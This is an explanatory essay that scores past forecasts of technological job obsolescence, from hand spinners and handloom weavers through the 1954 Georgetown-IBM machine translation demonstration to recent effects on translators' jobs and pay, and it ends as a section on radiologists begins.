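# The track record of predictions that technology would make human roles obsolete

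## What a forecast of obsolescence claims and how to score it

An obsolescence forecast is a claim that a named technology will end, or nearly end, the need for people in a named role, usually by some date. A role is an occupation or military function that employers or armed forces hire for, such as translator, radiologist or fighter pilot. It consists of many individual tasks, such as reading a scan or drafting a page. Engineers, economists, generals and journalists have issued such forecasts for more than a century, and the spread of AI has led to new ones that cover much of office work. The target dates of many older forecasts have now passed, and people cite those forecasts, usually as a reason to discount the new ones. Whether they are a good reason depends on what each forecaster claimed and how people came to remember the forecast.

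### An old worry

The fear that machines will put people out of work is older than the forecasts, and Küsters and Schneider, in *What is technological unemployment*, trace it back to Aristotle. The World Economic Forum's *Automation anxiety dates back to the late 16th century* says that Elizabeth I "supposedly" refused a patent for a knitting machine to protect the young women who knitted for a living. The argument became a regular part of economics with the Industrial Revolution, and Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, trace it from there. Sir James Steuart held in 1767 that machines would normally put people out of work only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only for a time. Five years later, Thomas Mortimer wished never to see saw mills, since they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human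 race". David Ricardo had long thought machinery was good for society in general, but in the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* he argued that it could make part of the population redundant. He thought this was a narrow case and expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour eventually.

Mokyr and colleagues conclude that large-scale technological unemployment did not happen. Workers in the early factory districts complained of long hours, and by the late nineteenth century most economists had stopped discussing the subject. Mokyr and colleagues also play down the role of machines in the Luddite riots of 1811–16 and the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32. Later work has cast doubt on both conclusions.

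Around 1770, before spinning machines spread, hand spinning employed about 8 percent of the British population, some 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider compares surveys from that time with 1,563 parishes' answers to the Poor Law Commissioners in the 1830s. In those answers, 34 percent of parishes reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Among places that appear in both surveys, more than 40 percent had spinning in 1770 and none had it in the 1830s. The new textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so the exact number of spinners who stayed out of work is unknown, but work for women almost certainly declined.

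To study the Swing riots, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, mapped threshing machines parish by parish from old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with the machines and 13.6 percent in those without. The link held when they used soil type to test whether the machines caused the riots, since heavy clay favoured wheat, the one crop that early machines threshed at a profit.

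After that the worry tended to fade in prosperous times and return in slumps. In 1930 Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous, meaning that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. A memorandum of March 1964 warned that computers and automation would cause mass unemployment. They did not, as *More than programming?* (2023) notes, though computers changed which jobs existed and what they paid. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* cited with approval a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's labour force might be enough to produce all the goods people demanded. By 2025 nothing close to that had happened. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of 127 studies of industrialised economies since the 1980s, found no evidence that information technology had replaced more work than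 it created, counting the work that came from higher incomes.

Nearly all of these writers were asking whether there would be enough work for everyone. An obsolescence forecast is narrower because it concerns a particular role, and it can be right even if total employment grows. Factories ruined the handloom weavers and frame knitters within about a generation after 1815, while total employment kept growing. Mokyr and colleagues explain that the general fear proved wrong because the machines of the day could do only a few of the things people do, they raised the demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and inventors created new products that the economists had not foreseen. A weaver's child could become a telegraph operator, but the new jobs did not save handloom weaving. *AI and the Economy* (2026) repeats the usual lesson that technology often destroys specific jobs without permanently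 cutting the total demand for labour, which does not help the people in those jobs.

Factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and demand for handloom weavers soared, according to *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*. The power loom later brought poverty and unemployment. Anyone who checked in 1800 on a forecast that textile machinery would make the weavers obsolete would have marked it wrong.

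### Three claims in one sentence

A typical obsolescence forecast combines three claims: that the machine will do the task, that the role will shrink, and that people should therefore act, most often by not training for it. A well-known example is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists. Each claim needs its own evidence. A test of the machine can settle the claim about the task. The claim about the role concerns employers and customers, so settling it requires data on headcounts, hours and pay. The advice also depends on how long training takes, what else the trainees could do, and which mistake would do more harm. A one-in-three chance that a trade will vanish may justify a school-leaver's decision to pick another without justifying a government's decision to close the schools that teach it.

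Forecasters seem to predict technology better than they predict its effects. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports how the group Arb Research scored hundreds of nonfiction predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made about thirty or more years ahead. Among predictions with a clear outcome, 110 of the 216 purely technological ones came true (51 percent), compared with 61 of the 173 about how technology would affect the economy and culture (35 percent). The gap appears for all three writers, but it is only suggestive, because Arb sorted the predictions in about eight weeks and none of the three was a labour economist.

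Military forecasts look even more accurate, partly because of what counted as success. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had ten senior army scientists check 81 forecasts for 2020, nearly all from the 1990s, and rated the overall accuracy as quite high. A forecast counted as entirely true if a fully tested prototype existed in any developed country, a firm offered the system for sale, or some force was using it experimentally. That is a sensible test of a claim about a machine, but a forecast of robot scouts could pass it without any human scout losing a post.

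Even a correct forecast about a role may call for different advice to different people. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by the economic historian Hillary Vipond, who used more than 170 million British census records from 1851 to 1911 to study English bootmaking as it mechanised. The trade lost 152,000 artisan jobs and gained 144,000 new ones, yet few working bootmakers lost their jobs, because the craft shrank mainly as young men stopped entering it. It would have been sound to advise young men against training as bootmakers, but most of those already in the trade had no need to leave.

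### Five conditions

For a role to vanish, five conditions have to hold.

Forecasters talk most about capability, which means that the machine does the task at the quality users need. That quality varies by user, so the same translation system can be good enough for a traveller reading a menu but not for a lawyer reading a contract.

Coverage means that the machine can do every task in the role. Any task it cannot do is a residual task, which an employer still needs someone to do. That person may hold a different job title, in which case the original role has still disappeared.

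The next stage is deployment, which requires a machine that is reliable, affordable and permitted in daily use. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and Caprettini and Voth date its faster spread to the years after 1810.

The demand condition is that the amount of output people want does not grow enough to offset the labour saved on each unit. Cheaper goods usually sell in larger quantities, so a technology that lowers prices by saving labour also creates some new work in the same role.

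The easiest condition to leave out of a forecast is that workers, employers, customers and opponents will not adapt in ways that restore the need for people. During the Swing riots, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, and Mokyr and colleagues count the riots among the few cases in which political action slowed mechanisation. Adaptation can also be quieter, as when employers give existing staff new duties, customers pay extra to deal with a person, or an enemy learns to jam drones.

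Some people will keep their jobs if any one of the five conditions fails, so a forecast of obsolescence needs all of them to hold. Suppose a forecaster gives each condition an 80 percent chance. If the five were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The true figure would be higher because meeting one condition can make others more likely. For example, a machine that does the task very well is more likely to be permitted and bought. A forecaster who shows only that a machine can do the task still has to argue for the other conditions. A role can also shrink badly when one or two of the conditions are only partly met.

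### The arithmetic of headcount

An accounting identity connects the conditions to a number of jobs:

workers needed = units of output × human hours per unit ÷ hours per worker

This identity is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself. It is useful because a forecaster who applies it has to say which term will change and by how much. Capability, coverage and deployment determine the human hours needed per unit of output, while demand determines how many units are produced. Adaptation can change any of the terms.

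A hypothetical insurance office settles 480,000 claims a year. Each claim takes 20 minutes of clerk time in total, so the office needs 160,000 hours of work a year, or 100 clerks at 1,600 hours each. A new tool cuts the time per claim to 12 minutes, and the office now needs 60 clerks for the same number of claims. To keep all 100, it needs 800,000 claims a year. That is a rise of 67 percent (20 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.67), which is larger than the 40 percent saving in time. Reaching it in ten years requires growth of about 5.2 percent a year.

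| Growth in claims per year | Claims after ten years | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 480,000 | 60 |
| 2% | 585,000 | 73 |
| 5.2% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 8% | 1,036,000 | 130 |

With the same tool, the office reduces its number of clerks by 40% or increases it by almost a third, depending on the market for insurance.

The growth in demand needed to keep the same number of workers rises steeply as the human share of the work shrinks. If the tool cut the time to 2 minutes, volume would have to rise tenfold, or 26 percent a year for a decade. In spinning, Schneider estimates that productivity rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, so keeping the same number of spinners would have required over a hundred times as much yarn. If the tool cut the time to zero, no growth in demand could preserve the role.

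People often forget that the number of workers needed also depends on how many hours each one works. Mokyr and colleagues cite estimates that the average employee in the industrialised West worked about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. If output and the hours needed per unit had stayed the same, this fall alone would have nearly doubled the number of workers needed.

### Scoring the date and the reasoning

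Each forecast needs two scores because a single verdict of right or wrong leaves out too much. The timing score rates the predicted outcome as on time, late, not yet or impossible to score. The mechanism score rates the forecast's explanation of why the role would shrink as right, partly right or wrong.

Predicting whether something will happen and predicting when appear to be different skills. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts drawn from experts most often named events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date. Forecasters in their sample overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it.

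A forecast's date needs some tolerance. Kott and Perconti report that the study counted a forecast as successful if the event fell within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, early or late, so a forecast made in 1960 for 1980 has six years' leeway either way. For a claim that a role will be gone "by" a date, only the late limit matters. A role that disappears after that limit scores "late", and one that still employs many people scores "not yet". A role whose forecast date is still ahead also scores "not yet", but that doesn't count against the forecast.

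A forecast's mechanism score can differ from its timing score. If a forecaster expected a machine to eliminate a trade, and the trade disappeared on schedule because customers stopped wanting the product, the forecast was right about the timing but wrong about the mechanism. If the role survived, the reasoning can still be rated partly right, provided the machine did master the task and some other condition failed. The mechanism score is more useful for judging new forecasts, because the reasoning behind a forecast may apply to other roles, unlike its date.

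Many forecasts lack a date, a number or a clear verb. Kott and Perconti left out sources with a vague time horizon. Arb Research generally assigned undated predictions the average horizon of the same author's dated ones, which is a guess about what the author meant. It seems safer to treat the timing as impossible to score and still judge the mechanism. If a forecast gives no number, the scorer has to judge whether the role has "nearly ended". A role that has lost 95 percent of its people meets that description, and one that has lost 10 percent does not. For losses in between, the scorer should report the size of the fall and leave the verdict open.

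"Replace" is the most ambiguous verb in these forecasts. It can mean that the machine does the task, that it does most of what the worker does, or that the worker's post disappears. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) gives a workable rule, which is to score a vague forecast only when all reasonable readings of it turn out true or all turn out false. One forecast he found too vague to score, from 1964, was of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Scorers should also keep a forecast's hedges. Kott and Perconti changed statements that a technology might possibly arrive by 2020 into statements that it would, which makes scoring easier but penalizes forecasters who were careful to express uncertainty.

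Scoring choices can largely determine a forecaster's measured accuracy. Assessments that Karnofsky cites found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, and that those for 2019 were false almost three times as often as true. Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. Luu and the other assessors may have graded different predictions, but stricter grading by Luu probably explains much of the difference.

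### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes. Writers list prescient forecasts if they think it feasible and failures if they don't. Writing about machines and jobs leans towards the failures, because a famous person's confident mistake makes a better story than a correct forecast that some trade would dwindle. For example, the newsletter Pessimists Archive goes decade by decade from the 1920s through alarms about automation, most of which came to little.

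A fairer sample is a list of forecasts fixed before anyone knows the outcomes. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000, and a panel later judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38 to 39 percent for horizons up to ten years and 14 percent beyond that. Those figures are for technologies, and no comparable list seems to exist for forecasts about single roles, though the 2013 estimate that put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation covered hundreds of occupations at once. A collection of famous failures can therefore show how such forecasts go wrong and which condition did not hold, but not how likely the next forecast is to fail.

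A correct warning can be forgotten, as happened with hand spinning. In 1780 a booklet proposed taxing spinning machines because they were replacing workers, and over the next fifty years the machines replaced nearly all the hand spinners. Schneider finds that common accounts of technology and work omit the episode, partly because the spinners were women whose jobs left few records. The Luddites, whose name came to stand for being wrong about machines, appear in those accounts far more often.

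## Translators: when would the machine be good enough?

Forecasts that machines would replace translators date from January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. For about six decades, machines translated too badly for most paying customers, so the forecasts failed on capability and the other four conditions hardly mattered. Machines now produce a large share of written translation, which has affected translators' pay and, less clearly, their numbers.

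### The 1954 demonstration

The demonstration was on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences spelled in Latin letters, and an IBM 701, a computer that covered about as much floor as a tennis court, printed them in English. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page the next day. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, thinks machine translation has probably never had wider publicity. The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings.

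Each Russian entry in the dictionary came with one or two English equivalents and up to three codes. The first code selected a rule. The other two were labels that the program could check for when it applied a rule to a neighbouring entry. In simplified form, the rules were:

| First code | What the program checked | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Does the previous word carry 21? | If yes, swapped the two words; used the first equivalent either way |
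| 121 | Does the next entry carry 221 or 222? | 221: first equivalent; 222: second |
| 131 | Does the previous entry carry 23? | If yes, second equivalent in the same order; if no, first equivalent in reversed order |
| 141 | Does the previous entry carry 241 or 242? | 241: first equivalent; 242: second |
| 151 | Does the next word carry 25? | If yes, second equivalent; if no, first |
| No number | Nothing | Used the first equivalent in the same order |

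The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, in the team's spelling. The dictionary gave *gyeneral* the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. When the program reached *mayor*, it checked the previous word, found the code 21 and swapped the two words.

The program chose between meanings in much the same way. The stem *ugl-* can mean coal or angle, and its code, 121, made the program check the ending. In *ugla*, the ending *-a* carried the code 222, which selected the second meaning, "angle". The ending also had a first code, 131, which made the program check the stem for the code 23. The stem didn't have it, so the program translated the ending as "of" and put it before the noun. Thirteen entries handled like this produced a line that most newspapers quoted: "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." The program could select "angle" without any information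 about geometry because the Russian words for coal and angle take different endings.

The team also made the task easier by picking the sentences. Most of the sixty or so came from organic chemistry, and many were close variants, such as "They prepare TNT", "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of coal". The dictionary listed only two of the many translations of the Russian preposition *k*.

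The forecast came from Léon Dostert, who headed Georgetown's language institute and had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, traces the wording to IBM's press release. Dostert said that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "may well be an accomplished fact" for "important functional areas of several languages". He added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other.

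Newspapers were less careful. The *Christian Science Monitor* wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected several electronic "brains" to be translating all languages "with equal aplomb" within a few years. Nearly all the papers also reported Dostert's guess that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Dostert did not say in any of these statements that translators would lose their jobs. The forecast was about the task of translation, though readers could easily infer that the translator's role would become obsolete.

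### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already advised against expecting so much. In 1951 he became the first person to hold a post in machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he organised the 1952 conference that turned Dostert from a sceptic into an enthusiast. Bar-Hillel (1953) thought that fully automatic translation of high accuracy was "out of the question in the near future".

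Seven years later, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued for this view in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Every reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work that out.

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by examining enough words on either side of it. Most of the field had accepted this idea, and Bar-Hillel used his example to challenge it. He replied that the surrounding words do not contain the answer. Readers get it from knowing how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and the story never mentions their sizes.

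Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone should give the machine this knowledge. He thought that would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", and that even an encyclopedia would not be enough. A person who knows that a room contains eight chairs can infer endless other facts when needed, such as that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

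He admitted that such sentences might be rare, with perhaps none in a whole scientific article. But if they appear occasionally and nobody can predict where, someone has to check the entire text. He therefore concluded that any service promising the quality of a qualified human translator would need a post-editor, who corrects a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Post-editing is now a large part of the profession.

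Bar-Hillel also saw that better machines could make checking harder. A machine with a specialised glossary will translate a chemical term correctly almost every time. In the rare text where the term means something else, the machine will produce a sentence that makes sense but is wrong, so the post-editor has no reason to question it.

Bar-Hillel made this argument in an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), but he still saw a use for machines. One of the paper's section headings describes high-quality, partly mechanised commercial translation as attainable in the near future. He blamed his colleagues for holding out for full automation when they could have built a partly mechanised system.

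### What the ALPAC committee measured

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent a reported $20 million on machine translation. To find out what they were getting for the money, its agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) starts with the market for translators, then turns to the machines.

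The committee found that there were more translators than work for them. About 500 were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 in an average month. Fewer than 5,000 people in the United States worked in the field, including part-timers. The committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to spend so much on mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry". In 1953 Bar-Hillel had described a severe shortage of people who could translate scientific material, and a shortage was one of the reasons for funding the research.

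The committee judged quality partly on reading tests by the American Institutes for Research. The tests compared people who read Russian scientific papers in a human translation with people who read the Air Force machine's output, either raw or post-edited.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
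| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These losses are moderate. Readers could follow most of the raw output, though the committee called it slow and painful to read, and some of it was misleading. One system gave several English words wherever it could not select one, so short space flights became "momentary/transitory/short orbital flights".

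Cost was a bigger problem for the machines. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, explains how the committee counted readers' time as part of the price. Let *H* be the cost of producing a human translation, *M* the cost of raw machine output, and *t* the value of the time one person needs to read the human version. The committee assumed that raw output takes twice as long to read. With *n* readers, the totals are:

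human translation: *H* + *nt*

raw machine output: *M* + 2*nt*

Human translation is cheaper once *n* exceeds (*H* − *M*) ÷ *t*, which was about 20 readers on the committee's figures. By the same formula, machine translation is cheaper when only one or two people will read the text. This result had little practical use in 1966, but it describes fairly well how people now use free translation on the web, where each page is translated for a single reader.

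Post-editing did not make machine translation economical. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown team tried to produce useful output but had to post-edit it, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver an average document, mostly because of editing, production and queues. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, or 78 days for a document of 10,000 words. According to figures the National Academies published with the report, post-editing accounted for 31 percent of the cost of machine translation. Of the 22 translators the committee asked to compare the two kinds of work, eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference.

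The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". That forecast was right for the next decade or two. Hutchins agrees that the quality of machine translation was poor and that the committee was right to recommend practical aids for translators, such as glossaries and databases of terms. He criticises it for considering only the American government's need for translations of Russian documents, when growing international trade was creating other needs. He also sees a flaw in how the committee compared general-purpose systems with twelve sentences from the 1954 system. That system was built to handle only a restricted set of sentences, while the general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental, were given unprepared text.

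Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, so the committee may have helped make its pessimism come true. The effect was probably limited, because Georgetown had lost its funding in 1963, before the committee existed, and some projects continued into the 1970s. The methods that eventually worked also needed large amounts of digital translated text and computers that could process it, and funding more hand-written rules would not have supplied either.

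### From rules to language models

The way round Bar-Hillel's objection was to stop writing rules. In the late 1980s a group at IBM began to estimate translations from documents that people had already translated. Given a Russian sentence *R*, a statistical system of this kind searches for the English sentence *E* that gives the highest value of

P(*E*) × P(*R* | *E*)

The first term is the probability of *E* as a piece of English, which the system estimates from English text. The second is the probability of *R* as a translation of *E*, which it estimates from pairs of translated sentences. If "ore" and "iron" often occur near each other, the first term is higher for translations that use them together. This is a version of Weaver's idea about neighbouring words. Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey had criticised relying too much on statistics.

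Frey, an economist at Oxford, writes that the public first encountered machine translation through Babel Fish, a free website launched in 1997. Google Translate followed in 2006, using the statistical method, and became a phone app in 2010. In 2016 Google began replacing the statistical system with a neural network, which processes a whole sentence and generates the translation word by word. A year later Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. They developed and tested it on translation, as *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out.

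That paper also describes where much of the data came from. Since the 1990s many translators have used translation memories, programs that store each sentence with its translation so that nobody has to translate the same sentence twice. These programs also built up a large stock of matched sentences for training machines.

A large language model learns by predicting text across much of what people have written. It learns a great deal about the sizes of boxes and pens this way, without anyone having to write the encyclopedia, and it can draw inferences from that knowledge. Current models translate the toy-box story correctly, so Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could do it, although his forecast for the near future held for half a century.

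### Human parity and how to test it

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Hassan and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for human and machine translations of the same test set. The judges, who were bilingual crowd workers, scored one sentence at a time. On a standard set of news stories, they rated the machine's sentences about as highly as those of professional translators.

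Under that definition, a test can show parity simply because the judges miss the differences. Two groups soon repeated the comparison with more sensitive tests. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave Microsoft's output to professional translators. The translators had no significant preference on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but when they saw whole documents, they preferred the human version in 52 percent of comparisons and the machine's in 37 percent. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence, such as a name that changes spelling between paragraphs or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

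Toral and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test set had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. For sentences originally written in Chinese, judges rated the human translations higher than the machine's, and professionals saw a wider gap than amateurs did. By 2020 several of these critics had joined in recommending that later tests use, among other things, whole documents, professional judges and texts originally written in the source language.

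The 2018 result was still a large advance on the "momentary/transitory/short" of 1964, and the systems have improved a lot since. In 2026 the remaining weaknesses depend on the language and the type of text. Olga Beregovaya, an executive at the translation company Smartling, said in Chain of Thought's *Does AI replace human translators?* (2026) that quality drops in languages with little training data. She said the output still reads fluently, so the mistakes are now in facts and cultural references rather than grammar. These are the plausible errors that Bar-Hillel worried about. Smartling sells a mix of machine and human translation, so Beregovaya has a reason to stress the need for both, but people without that interest report similar faults.

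The share of work that customers already trust to machines may be better evidence than any test. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports figures that Peng Tianyang, who heads a school of translation in Beijing, presented in June. Companies in China now deliver nearly 30 percent of translation tasks with no human work and about 40 percent as machine output that people have edited. Peng also said that no reputable publisher would print a machine's translation unedited. So machine translation became good enough for tourists and curious readers by about 2010 and for much business text in the 2020s, but it still isn't good enough for literary publishers.

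### Jobs kept growing, then slowed

Employment in translation grew even as machine translation improved. In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel (2022) tracked employment in occupations that writers on automation often name as vulnerable. In 2008 the Bureau counted 50,900 interpreters and translators in the United States and projected growth of 22 percent, to 62,200, by 2018. The actual number in 2018 was 76,100, a rise of 49 percent, even though Google Translate reached most people's phones during that decade.

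The Bureau attributes the growth it still expected after 2019 to globalisation, as more businesses need translation. Its count combines interpreters, who work with speech, and translators, who work with text, so rapid growth in hospital or court interpreting could hide a weak market for written work. Growth also doesn't show that machine translation had no effect, because the occupation might have grown faster without it.

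Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, tried to measure that missing growth by comparing 695 local labour markets across the United States after 2010, when Google Translate came out as an app. They used each area's interest in Google Translate as a measure of how much people there used machine translation, and found that the number of translators grew more slowly where use was higher. Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than would otherwise have been expected, which is more than a third of the 76,100 people in the occupation in 2018. Frey and Llanos-Paredes also report that demand for foreign-language skills fell in other jobs.

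A simple comparison of places could mislead because a city with many recent immigrants, for instance, may have both more interest in Google Translate and more work for interpreters. The two economists therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the app but has no other connection to translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the effect in places where it should not appear. The result held up under both checks.

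The measure of use is open to doubt. Bureau Works, a company that sells translation software, objects that ordinary people look up Google Translate to read web pages, while the large companies that pay for most translation buy it through long-term contracts. The point is fair, though the company has an interest in the matter. Translators also often work for clients in other cities. If a firm in Boston stops sending work to a freelancer in Denver, the loss appears in Denver, and a comparison between cities will partly miss the effect. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size, and the data end in 2023, too early to reveal much about the effect of language models.

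The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds turning points in the American data when Google Translate arrived and again when language models did. It reports that around 2010, growth in the number of translators slowed to a crawl and their pay began to fall relative to the average worker's. Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's figure of 49 percent growth over 2008–18, unless most of that growth came early or the two sources counted translators differently. Relative pay could have fallen in either case.

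Changes in demand show up sooner on freelance platforms, where clients can stop ordering from one week to the next. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* uses Google's switch to neural translation as a natural experiment, because the new system covered some languages but not others. Orders on one large platform fell considerably for the languages it covered, and more for standardised jobs than for creative ones. ChatGPT brought a second drop. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), the numbers of writing and translation jobs and of active freelancers both fell after its release. Jobs fell faster, so the remaining freelancers faced more competition.

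Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), by contrast, reported that translation apps had not reduced the number of job advertisements for language professionals. But its data cover 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT, and advertisements for staff jobs leave out most freelance work, where the losses have been easiest to see.

### Pay, post-editing and the way in

Rates per word have fallen further than headcounts. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, follows four translators. One, Anna, founded a translation company in 2017, when good written work paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters. The usual rate is now 150 to 200 yuan, and offers of 30 or 40 are common at the bottom of the market. Since 2024 agencies have repeatedly cut rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time and have stopped paying for repeated text. The comparison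 exaggerates the fall somewhat, because the 2017 figure is for high-end work. The pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies from China also hurt these translators.

Much of the remaining work is post-editing, which pays less per word because the machine is assumed to have done most of the work. Translators often dispute this. The four in China say that checking a draft pays less but isn't much less work, and the 22 translators in the 1960s could not agree on whether it was any easier. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that translators have their own uses for AI tools, and that problems arise when a client treats the machine's draft as nearly finished and hires someone to "fix" it, which leaves the translator little say over the text. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) also blames the software less than the way companies organise the work.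 It describes a splitting market in which cheap, routine translation is under threat, while jobs that combine languages with technology appear to be doing well.

New translators are the worst affected. They used to learn on cheap, simple orders, which machines now do. Clients with difficult work want translators with years of experience, which beginners no longer have a way to get. The four accounts in 虎嗅网 describe this as a closed loop, and two of the younger translators have moved to other careers or kept translation as a sideline. In 2025 the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the best-known schools for translators, announced that it would close its in-person graduate programmes in summer 2027. Many observers blamed AI, though a school can close for several reasons.

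Interpreting has held up better, particularly at the high end of the market. Anna's company charged 3,500 yuan for a day of interpreting in 2017 and can now charge direct clients up to 8,000 for high-end medical work. Confidential meetings and fast exchanges between specialists still require a person in the room who can react and take responsibility. AI subtitles have taken over from interpreters at small and medium-sized events, and interpreting orders have fallen by 20 percent or more, according to the article. By Peng's figures, 73 percent of Chinese clients need in-person interpreting and 60 percent need written translation.

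Peng also gave the most striking contrary evidence, which 樊 reports: about 6.867 million people work in translation in China, and the number is growing by 0.9 percent a year. That is about ninety times the American count for a population about four times as large, so the Chinese figure must include many people who translate only occasionally or as part of another job. Headcounts also react slowly to falling demand, because a translator whose orders have halved is still counted. The industry's output fell in 2025. Peng warned against reading too much into that because the statistics leave out technology firms that sell AI translation, but translators no longer earn the money that has moved to those firms.

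### Scoring the forecasts

Dostert's forecast was late. Five years from January 1954 is January 1959, or mid-1960 with a 30 percent margin. Two years after that, Georgetown's own system still needed post-editors. If "meaning conversion" includes rough translations that let a reader follow a foreign text, the forecast came true between 1997 and 2006, about four decades late. If it requires output that a paying client accepts unedited, the forecast came true in the 2020s, and only for part of the market. On mechanism, the forecast scores as partly right. Computers did learn to convert meaning "in important functional areas", but they learned from millions of human translations instead of using the hundred rules Dostert expected. The newspapers' version, in which computers handle all languages equally well, has still not come true.

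Bar-Hillel and ALPAC were right about the near future, and most of their reasons still hold. Bar-Hillel identified what the machines lacked, but he was wrong to conclude that they could never have it. He was also too optimistic about how soon partly mechanised translation would become a commercial service, since post-editing saved nobody any money in the 1960s.

A later forecast was more accurate. For the study *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues asked several hundred AI researchers in 2016 when machines would reach various milestones. One was translating as well as someone fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. The median answer was about 2024, and language models had reached that standard by then. Perhaps the forecast was accurate because it specified how good the machine had to be and came from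 people who could already see neural translation working.

The forecast that machine translation will leave almost no work for human translators has not yet come true. Tens of thousands of people in the United States still do the job, and many more do it in China. But the written half of the job pays less, offers less independence and is harder to enter than in 2010, mainly because of machine translation, the cause forecasters had been citing since 1954. In 2010, it would have been bad advice to tell students that translation was a safe career because fifty-six years of forecasts had failed. Those failures showed that the machines of the time were not good enough, but gave no indication of when machines would become good enough.

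## Radiologists: is the task the whole job?

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Within about a year of the most famous forecast of their obsolescence, software matched specialists at parts of their central task, reading images, but the number of radiologists kept rising. Forecasts about translators, by contrast, failed for decades because machine translation was poor. The early radiology programs could each answer only one question about one kind of image, and radiologists do much other work besides reading images. Rules on payment and liability also limited the software's use, while doctors ordered more scans.

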